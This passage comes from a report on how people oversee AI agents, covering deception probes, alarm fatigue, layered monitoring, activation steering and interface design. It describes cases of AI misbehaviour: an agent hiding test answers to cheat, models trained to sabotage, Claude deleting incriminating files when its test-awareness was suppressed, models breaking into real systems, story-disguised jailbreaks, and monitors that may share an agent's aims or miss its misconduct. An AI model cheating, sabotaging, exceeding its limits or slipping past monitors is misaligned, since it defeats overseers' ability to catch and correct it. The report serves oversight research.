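| The same, if 1,000 good steps fool both | 86 | 1,180 | 7% | 105 hours |

The second check discards nine or ten of the bad steps that the probe caught. The probe missed another five, so about 15 of the 100 bad steps never reach a person.

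The last row of the table does not assume that the two checks err independently. The 2% figure might come from tests on ordinary steps, but the second check runs only on steps that the probe has already wrongly flagged. An agent that writes fake scam messages to test a fraud filter could set off false alarms from both a deception probe and a language model. If one in ten of the probe's false alarms is of this kind, the reviewing time more than quadruples.

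Shared errors on bad steps are harder to notice, because the second check isn't run on the five steps that the probe missed. The company could run it on every step, but that would cost much more and would help only if the second check caught misconduct that the probe misses. The figures of 95% and 90% would also come from tests on known kinds of misconduct, and both checks could miss a new kind completely.

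Real-time oversight adds a problem of timing. Twenty-four hours of reviewing a day is just about enough to keep one person busy around the clock. If alarms arrive at random, the average wait before a lone reviewer opens one settles at

T × r / (2 × (1 − r))

where T is the five minutes a review takes and r is the share of time the reviewer is busy, here about 0.99. That comes to more than four hours. With a second person on duty, the wait falls to about a minute, although alarms that come in bursts would take longer.

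An agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards as well as human review. For example, the software could hold each flagged step until someone has looked at it. In the example with two reviewers, this would delay about 200 harmless steps a day by roughly six minutes each, which seems worth accepting to stop the harmful ones.

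### Floods of alarms

Excessive alarms were a problem in control rooms long before AI agents existed. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later an explosion injured 26 people. Liquid had built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open, an error much like the one at Three Mile Island. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which was too fast for anyone to pick out the few that mattered.

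The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, publishes widely used guidance on alarm rates. For normal operation, it considers an average of one alarm every ten minutes acceptable, one every five minutes manageable, and more than one a minute very likely unacceptable. The probe alone would raise one every nine seconds, but the second check reduces this to a manageable one every five minutes. However, the standard may be too generous for people overseeing AI. A refinery alarm usually identifies a measurement that is out of range, whereas someone who receives a deception alarm still has to work out whether any deception took place.

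People also respond less to alarms they expect to be false. James Bliss and colleagues tested this in 1995 by interrupting people's work with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. A reviewer who did the same with the probe's unfiltered alarms would open about one in 100, and would probably see only one of the day's 95 true alarms.

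Experienced professionals don't always behave like this. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined records of alerts that warn American air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet the researchers found little sign that false alerts made controllers ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often act before the alert sounds, so they don't depend on it. An overseer of AI agents usually has less information, and the controllers' alerts, which were right about half the time, were far more reliable than an alert that is right 1% of the time.

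### Missing what rarely appears

Even a reviewer who opens every alarm may miss the bad steps, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But Michael Van Wert and colleagues found in 2009 that it persisted when people searched simulated luggage X-rays, even if they could correct themselves. Reviewing an agent's work is probably closer to searching luggage, since it takes judgement as well as a quick look.

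This research gives another reason to filter alarms before people see them. If reviewers missed 30% of the 95 true alarms in the probe's unfiltered output, they would catch about 67. The second check discards nine of those true alarms, but about three in ten of the alarms it passes on are true. If reviewers missed 16% of the remaining 86 true alarms, they would catch about 72. By this rough estimate, reviewers would find more bad steps with the second check than without it. The miss rates come from research with pictures, so the real gain could be smaller or larger.

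In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and found that a warning aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was generally worse than none. This threshold is easy to misapply when misconduct is rare. The probe in the example is right about 99% of the time, but so few of its alarms are true that people may stop answering them. A device that never raised an alarm would be right even more often, on about 99.99% of steps. The share of alarms that are true and the share of bad steps missed are much more useful to an overseer.

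### Approving an agent's commands

Many people who supervise coding agents already answer frequent requests for approval. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks its user before running commands that could change something. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. It had warned a few months earlier that constant requests can cause "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

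A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are presumably fine. To measure fatigue directly, researchers would have to plant harmful commands among the requests and count how often users approved them. Still, the conditions resemble those in the visual search experiments. The right answer is nearly always yes, and each "no" interrupts the user's own work.

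Experienced users often stop approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run commands without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every command to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they gave the agent, but the pattern suggests that people can supervise actively without approving every command.

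Developers can also reduce the number of requests. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, where it could do little damage, requests in the company's own use fell by 84%. Anthropic's automatic mode, introduced in 2026, goes further and has a model decide which actions to block. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. A 17% miss rate would be alarming in a safety system. Users who approve almost everything may miss more, but the figures don't include a test of people on the same 52 actions.

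### Probes on live traffic

The best published error rates for probes in commercial use come from systems that detect misuse by people. The table compares Kramár and colleagues' selected cyberattack probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job.

| Text | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
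| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless requests | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in very long requests | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over several messages | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither reader is better on every kind of request. The probe does well on long requests, while the language model is roughly twice as good at recognising attacks that build up gradually or are disguised as stories. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary requests would produce about 7,000 false alarms, so a probe like this one could not send its alarms straight to people.

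Kramár and colleagues set two cutoffs so that only uncertain cases go to a language model. The software accepts requests with probe scores below the lower cutoff and flags those above the upper one. A combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased errors because it began reversing correct probe decisions.

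Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack. When Kramár and colleagues chose the cutoff for their probes, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, so a single miss can still count for much more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count about as much as 1,000 false alarms. A company whose agents can delete customers' data might choose a different balance.

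Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange between a user and Claude. The probe averages its scores over a short run of tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which combines its score with the output of a separate language model.

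Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would end in a refusal. Checking every exchange with a language model would have taken more than 40 times as much computation. Hired attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get around the system, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

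The probe and the separate language model appear to make partly different mistakes, and a combination of the two resisted known attacks better than either did alone. This suggests that activations can add something to a text-based check, at least for requests about weapons. The results don't show whether the same is true when the model itself is misbehaving.

The software can respond to these alarms by refusing to answer, so no person needs to handle them while the user waits. A false alarm leaves the user without an answer, and 500 such refusals in a million exchanges may be tolerable. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of those 500 cases would need about 42 hours. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do more damage than refusing to answer a question, so low false-alarm rates matter more for agents.

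### Monitoring the developers' own agents

Developers have begun to use probes on their own agents too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system whose first layer is activation probes. A model then reviews the agent's work, another agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond. These people most closely match the operators this report is about, but they receive a case that several pieces of software have already selected and interpreted.

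Many monitors still read text and actions. Typically, one advanced agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to Lindsey, one current priority of Anthropic's interpretability team is to catch misconduct that models don't put into words, both during training and in use.

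Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how many transcripts a scan can flag. After finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Reviewing these at five minutes each would have taken people about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 years of full-time work for one person.

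The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test well whether the method misses things. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic found while gathering files for METR. The later search reviewed text after the incidents instead of activations as they happened, so it is evidence about staged review in general, not live readings.

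Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* that the company added real-time monitoring after these incidents. To judge how well such a system works, outsiders would need to know how many actions it checks, how many it flags and what happens to the flags. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions, and includes Anthropic's first set. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures.

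### Should a person read internals at all?

Models already read most of the flagged material, so developers could show people no internals at all. A model would read the activations, or text derived from them, and give a person only its conclusion.

The obvious argument for this arrangement is the volume of text. If each of a verbaliser's explanations is 500 tokens long, or roughly 375 words, someone who reads 240 words a minute would need an hour and 18 minutes to read 50 of them. An agent could finish its job in that time. A model can read the explanations much faster and compare many of them to find the claims that recur.

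A person also has no special ability to check a reading against the raw activations. When role-play sets off an alarm, a language model can read the surrounding text just as a person can.

But models can fail to make good use of accurate readings, as the agents in *AuditBench* often did. A model could also repeat a verbaliser's false claim in a confident summary, and a person who saw only the summary could not notice that the claim contradicted the transcript.

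Shared errors are more likely when the monitor and the agent are closely related. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Two models with similar training may accept the same bad excuse. If the agent is deliberately working against its developer, the monitor might even share the agent's aims. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore want outside evaluators to test, among other claims, the claim that the monitors can be trusted.

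*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a human auditor caught saboteurs that an automated agent missed. Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work related to Anthropic, one blatantly and two subtly. The agent alone flagged only the blatant saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts but was lost in the averages and summaries. A human auditor who used the same agent and also read suspicious transcripts identified all three within two hours and correctly cleared two normal models.

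The experiment involved only five models, and the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. The auditor also read transcripts rather than internals, and had more time than a live overseer would. Even so, the useful step was going back from a summary to the original material, which an overseer who receives only a model's verdict can't do.

Accountability is the other argument for keeping a person involved. Someone has to answer for the decision to stop a job that a customer is paying for, or to let it continue. But putting a person at the end of the process doesn't by itself make anyone meaningfully responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes human operators as being in a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. An overseer who has five minutes to approve a model's conclusion without seeing what it was based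 on would be in that position.

There is a strong case for having models do the first review, because people can't handle the volume, but a much weaker one for hiding the readings from people. Showing a reviewer the flagged passage, the probe's score and the model's explanation would add little to the time a review takes, and the reviewer would know to look more carefully if the score and the explanation disagreed. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, since no published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who see this information with reviewers who see only a model's verdict.

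People could also check the alarms that the models discard, but simple spot checks would reveal little. In the example, the second check discards about 9,800 alarms a day, of which nine or ten are true. A person who read 300 of them at random would spend 25 hours, longer than it takes to review all the surviving alarms, and would have about a one-in-four chance of finding even one true alarm. Developers can learn more about missed misconduct from cases where they already know the answer. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks for this purpose, and also audits its current internal traffic.

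## Can overseers correct a model by changing its internals?

A reviewer who confirms an alarm still has to correct the model. If the interface can change the model's activations as well as read them, the reviewer can steer the model instead of stopping it or giving it a new instruction.

### Adding, removing and capping

Let h be an activation at one layer and v a direction for some trait, scaled to a length of 1, so that the projection of h onto v is simply h · v. The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the vector:

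h ← h + αv

The arrow means the new value replaces the old one. α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reduces the trait. The software makes the same change at every token, whatever the model was already doing.

A second operation removes the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · v)v

Removing a direction v from a model's activations sets their projection onto v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Arditi and colleagues used removal in 2024 to influence whether models refuse requests.

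Capping acts only when the projection leaves a set range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use it to enforce a minimum, or floor, τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the projection is 1.2 and the floor is 2.0. The difference, −0.8, is negative, so the formula subtracts −0.8v. This adds 0.8v to the activation and raises the projection to 2.0. If the projection is 2.5, the difference is positive, so the formula subtracts 0 and the activation does not change.

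| Operation | Projection of 1.2 becomes | Projection of 2.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.8v | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Remove v | 0 | 0 |
| Cap with a floor of 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Adding 0.8v corrects the first activation but pushes the second further than necessary. Capping also corrects the first but leaves the second unchanged, so it suits an overseer who doesn't want to disturb a model that is behaving well.

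### Controls that people have used

TalkTuner is a chatbot with a panel of guesses about its user. People steer it by clicking an arrow beside a guess, which fixes that guess at 100% or 0%. The software then adds a vector for that category, multiplied by 8, to the activations in ten of the model's layers until the chatbot finishes its reply.

Chen and colleagues took these vectors from a second set of probes, separate from the ones that produce the percentages on the panel. They trained this second set on the last token of the user's message, where the model is about to answer the request. To compare the two sets, they steered the chatbot towards opposite categories, such as male and female, and asked it questions like how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the categories. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions with vectors from the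 second set, and for 80% to 93% with vectors from the first, although the first set was slightly better at reading the attributes.

Steering could also make the chatbot give false answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Participants rated their wish to use the control at 6.00 out of 7, and five of the 19 said, unprompted, that they preferred it to rewriting their messages. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the control with a plain correction such as "I'm a man".

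Research tools such as Goodfire's Ember let users turn individual features up or down. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes one way to do this. The software sets a sparse autoencoder's feature to a chosen value, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that the edit changes only the chosen feature. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares another Goodfire method, Auto Steer, with ordinary prompting and reports that Auto Steer had serious difficulty keeping the text coherent.

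The Assistant Axis has an online demonstration that shows capped and uncapped replies side by side. Huang and colleagues point out that such tools are meant mainly to help researchers understand a method intuitively. The side-by-side view makes the effect of steering much easier to judge than it is for a person supervising a single live agent, who never sees what the agent would have done without steering.

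### Steering against a written prompt

An overseer could often just tell the model what to do, so steering has to be compared with a prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did this for 500 concepts at a time on two small Gemma 2 models. Each model had to answer an ordinary request while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave the reply between 0 and 2 points each for including the concept (C), addressing the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

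score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent reply about the bridge still gets zero if it ignores the user's question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the concepts. They measured the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

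| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. If a designer puts a slider under an accurate probe's bar and uses the probe's direction to steer the model, the overseer may get an accurate reading but a useless control.

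Turning up the strength did not solve the problem, because it made the replies less relevant to the request with every method. The researchers had also tuned the strength for each concept in advance, which an overseer facing an unfamiliar fault would have no time to do.

Getting a model to mention a bridge is quite different from stopping misconduct. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. That training gives overseers a good reason to try an instruction first, but it helps less when the model has stopped following instructions.

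Steering has improved since then. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully and got results close to those of one kind of fine-tuning, though still worse than prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the steering strength from token to token to imitate how a prompt changes the activations. This method compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*, but prompting remained better for complex instructions.

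*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including that one, for side effects as well as strength. On both of the Gemma 2 models tested, any form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also did more damage elsewhere. When requests were in languages other than English, steering often kept its intended effect, but the replies tended to lose more fluency and relevance.

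### Side effects on other behaviour

Anthropic found early on that changing a model's internals can have side effects. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), it adjusted 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Within a moderate range of strengths, the model kept most of its general knowledge, and adjusting two features related to neutrality reduced nine kinds of social bias. Outside that range, the model's accuracy dropped sharply.

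Even within the range, a feature's label didn't reliably predict its effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion had a much larger effect on answers about immigration than a feature about immigration did. In a small comparison, though, prompts had off-target effects of a similar size, so an overseer can't assume that a written instruction changes only what it mentions.

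In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours and had another model score the replies for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

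Some of these effects reversed depending on which trait was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An overseer trying to make an agent more candid could therefore also make it less careful. Measuring the similarity between the two vectors would not have revealed this, because the result is the same whichever vector the overseer uses.

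Ong and colleagues could partly predict the side effects of steering a model without actually steering it. For major side effects, they were right 68% to 78% of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. An interface could show such a forecast beside a control, but at that accuracy it would give the wrong direction 22% to 32% of the time.

### A cap on the Assistant Axis

Capping has produced some of the more encouraging results. Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis by comparing a model's activations when it answered as itself with its activations when it played any of 275 characters, such as a jester or a ghost. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual assistant personality.

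The floor is near the ordinary assistant's average projection, so the cap presumably also makes small changes to many harmless replies. Capping only one layer had no useful effect, so the cap covers eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by giving it a harmful character to play. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

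Without steering, these jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. After a 60% reduction, 26% to 35% of them would still get harmful replies. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and floor that worked best on the same kinds of test, so the cap might do somewhat worse on new tests.

Lu and colleagues then replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model encouraged it. The capped model identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, capping stopped Qwen from reinforcing a user's delusion that they were uncovering a new kind of mind. A real user might have written different messages after the capped replies, and they recommend a study with people.

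This kind of cap would probably not help with the agent that hid test answers in the payment software. Models stayed near their usual personality while helping with code, so an agent could cheat on a programming task without its projection falling below the floor. The cap also runs automatically, so an overseer would at most choose the setting in advance.

### Using steering to test a model

Steering can also help explain a model's behavior. For example, researchers can suppress a model's internal representations of being tested and see whether it behaves differently.

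Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it said that it might be in a test. Anthropic then suppressed, one at a time, 14 directions that it thought might represent awareness of being tested, including features labelled "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

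Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. For some, the rate of misbehaviour also rose, to at most 8% to 9%, but for most it stayed at zero or between 1% and 5%. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody would log the deletion. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

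As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model did not misbehave in any of these runs, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the result. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

The 8% to 9% figure warrants caution because it comes from the most effective of the 14 directions. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions carried information about ethics as well, or that steering had impaired the model's reasoning. In other tests, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios without steering.

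Prompting may sometimes work better than changing a model's internals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose output contains a marker that is highly sensitive to whether a situation looks like a test. Telling the model in its system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering with vectors was less effective. However, such a prompt might not work on a model that is good at recognising tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

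The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also suggests that an overseer who corrects one fault in a running model could cause another. If an agent kept dismissing genuine documents as fake, an overseer might suppress the feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content". In Anthropic's automated audits, suppressing that feature made the model more likely to go along with harmful instructions.

### Steering and the ordinary controls

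An overseer can also pause the agent, reject an action it proposes, roll back its changes or rewrite its instructions. The table compares these controls with steering. The ratings for these controls are judgements about how they usually work, because none of the steering studies tested them with overseers.

| Control | Speed | Predictability | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Immediate | High, if it also stops programs the agent has started | Easy: see whether everything has stopped |
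| Reject an action | Immediate, if the agent waits for approval | High for that action, but the agent may try another way | Easy: the log shows whether the action ran |
| Roll back | Depends on the size of the change | High for files, but it can't recall a payment or an email | Easy: compare the files with the saved copy |
| Rewrite the instruction | As long as it takes to write, then the agent's next step | Moderate | Moderate: compare the work with the instruction |
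| Steer | The next token, once someone has chosen a direction and strength | Low without earlier tests on similar tasks | Hard: needs new tests of behaviour, including unrelated behaviour |

Steering is faster than a new instruction only if someone has prepared the control beforehand. Otherwise, while the agent keeps running, the overseer has to find a direction that affects the behaviour and then a strength that works without making the agent incompetent. Pausing the agent first removes the time pressure, but it also gives the overseer time to write a careful instruction.

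Suppose the engineer responds to the rising "reward hacking" bar by steering the agent away from reward hacking. Someone still has to remove the helper module with the test answers from the software. The agent's earlier text also remains in its context, and the agent may return to the same plan when the steering stops.

The bar is also no longer good evidence that the correction worked. If the software removes the direction that the bar measures, a reading taken at that layer afterward will be zero whether or not the agent is still cheating. To check the correction, the engineer would have to run tests the agent has never seen, or at least use a separate probe that doesn't depend on the same direction. Rewriting the instruction doesn't directly change what the bar measures, so a fall in its reading would then be slightly better evidence.

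Steering could give an overseer finer control than prompting, since Yang and colleagues note that a vector's strength can be adjusted directly and a prompt's can't. Steering can also work against text that is misleading the model, as the cap did with jailbreaks. It may therefore be most useful as a safeguard that developers test thoroughly and switch on before a run, keeping the ordinary controls for emergencies.

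None of the steering studies described here shows that overseers correct misbehaviour better by steering than by pausing, rejecting, rolling back or rewriting. TalkTuner gave people a steering control but didn't measure successful corrections. The benchmarks and the Assistant Axis experiments measured how steering affects models, without an overseer. On the present evidence, an overseer whose agent misbehaves should first pause it and undo the damage. Steering could then help diagnose the problem on a copy of the agent that has no access to the real payment system.

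## How should an interface for overseers be designed and tested?

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong before pausing an agent and undoing its damage, but may be looking at a different agent when the trouble starts. Suppose the engineer with the payment software now supervises six coding agents. The screen described here is one way to apply the evidence to that job, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

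The main view has a row for each agent with its task, its latest command and its measured state, which may differ from the state the engineer ordered. Each row shows only two or three readings, and the engineer selects the agent to see the rest. Huang and colleagues recommend this approach, known as progressive disclosure, and cite research in which explanations worked particularly well when people had asked for them. But a hidden reading can't warn anyone, so the designers have to guess in advance which kinds of misconduct the main view should show.

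### Readings, links and history

The screen should show each reading with its known error rate, because the height of a bar is not a probability. A line such as "3 in 10 alarms at this level were true" is easier to act on. The figure holds only for jobs like those in the tests, and only if misconduct is about as common as it was there. On an unfamiliar job, the screen should instead show "untested on this kind of work", although someone has to decide which jobs count as unfamiliar. A low figure may lead the engineer to skip alarms, but hiding it would only delay this, since the engineer would soon learn from experience that most alarms are false.

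When the engineer selects a reading, the interface opens the passage or command where it rose, because the engineer needs the context to tell cheating from a harmless comment about cheating. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar link in *MUSE*, for agents that analyse data. A second AI system reads the agent's logs while the agent works, divides them into steps and attaches a warning to any step that looks suspicious. The user can open the warning, read the reason for it and send the agent a suggested repair from there.

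Fifteen people did two tasks each. Five had raw logs, five had MUSE, and five had summaries with the same kind of warnings as MUSE but had to find the context and arrange repairs themselves. The MUSE group fixed 2.8 warnings per person on average, compared with 0.8 for the summary group (p = .012). But the MUSE and summary groups each succeeded at nine of their ten tasks, while the raw-log group succeeded at five of ten. MUSE saved a significant amount of time compared with raw logs, but not compared with the summaries.

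The link therefore led people to act on more warnings but did not measurably improve the finished work, though ten tasks per group are too few to detect a modest gain. Chen, Tong and colleagues also counted the warnings people fixed rather than faults planted in advance, so some of the repairs may have been unnecessary. Participants mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix and tended to leave those that required knowledge of the data. A deception alarm would probably be one of the harder warnings to act on.

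An engineer who follows links from flag to flag may also miss the step where the trouble began, because some readings rise only later. Each link should therefore open a few steps before the rise, though this gives the engineer more to read.

A strip beside each reading shows its history and marks the peaks, so the engineer can see a jump that happened while they were looking at another agent. Marks pile up over a long shift, and most will be false alarms. Letting the engineer clear each mark after checking it keeps the strip readable, but it could hide a pattern across several small rises. Greying out cleared marks instead of removing them is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves some clutter.

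### Alarms and actions

An alarm sounds when a reading crosses a threshold, because nobody can watch six sets of bars continuously. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that pausing a sound job wastes $20 and letting a bad step through costs $2,000. If p is the chance that the step is bad, pausing is worthwhile when

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 20

This holds when p is above about 1%. If the step only edits a draft and a miss would cost $40, p has to be above one-third. The screen should therefore use a lower threshold for deletions and payments than for edits. Someone first has to sort the agents' actions by risk, and even then an agent can do serious harm through a series of edits that each count as minor.

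The formula also leaves out the engineer's time, which hundreds of false alarms from a low threshold would quickly use up. The engineer knows the job and should be able to adjust the threshold, but a tired engineer will be tempted to raise it just to stop the alarms. The software could record every change and restore the original setting at the end of the shift.

The screen offers the ordinary controls (pause, reject, roll back and rewrite the instruction) but leaves out steering, whose effects are harder to predict and check. Pausing comes first, but pausing one of the six agents can hold up any others that depend on it, and an agent stopped halfway through updating a database may leave it unusable. The software could let the agent finish a short operation before halting, but this would give a misbehaving agent a few more seconds to do damage.

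The screen has no "approve" button for ordinary steps. This idea comes from co-design workshops, where Faas, Kerstan and colleagues had likely users help design an interface (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). Twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers from student tests. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the formatting of the answers had led them back to "old habits".

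The participants then made paper prototypes of a better interface. Two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only a button for finishing the task. All four added ways to group or sort the answers, so a person could start with those most worth checking. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues drew twelve design considerations from the workshops and research on what makes work satisfying. They studied people's approaches, experiences and needs, but did not measure how many grading errors people caught or whether the prototypes would have helped.

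Without the button, the record doesn't show whether an engineer who did nothing about a command had checked it and found it harmless or had never seen it. For payments and deletions, this difference matters enough that the agent should still wait for approval.

### The log and the work itself

The log records the agent's actions, the readings, what was on the screen and what the engineer decided, so that someone can later compare the decisions with the facts. The agents must not be able to edit it. A detailed log may lead the engineer to pause sound jobs for fear of being blamed for a missed alarm. If developers train later models on the log, they should leave out the readings so that the models don't learn to keep them low.

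The log can also help the engineer by showing what came of each decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months and found that they missed having this information. As part of their job, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. They described the work as "tedious" and "like a chore", and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

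In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. They used workshops, weekly meetings and questionnaires to examine whether the work was interesting, whether tutors felt competent and connected to other people, and whether the workload was bearable. They did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

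The tutors liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. But they doubted that their feedback mattered. They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that they had judged the same thing in opposite ways in two chats. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues conclude that people have to supply the standard that an interface displays. The engineer's company, for example, would have to decide whether an agent that skips a slow test is cheating.

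The log on the engineer's screen could show how a job they had stopped did on new tests, so the engineer would know whether stopping it was right. However, nobody would report most of the misconduct the engineer missed, so this feedback could make their record look better than it is.

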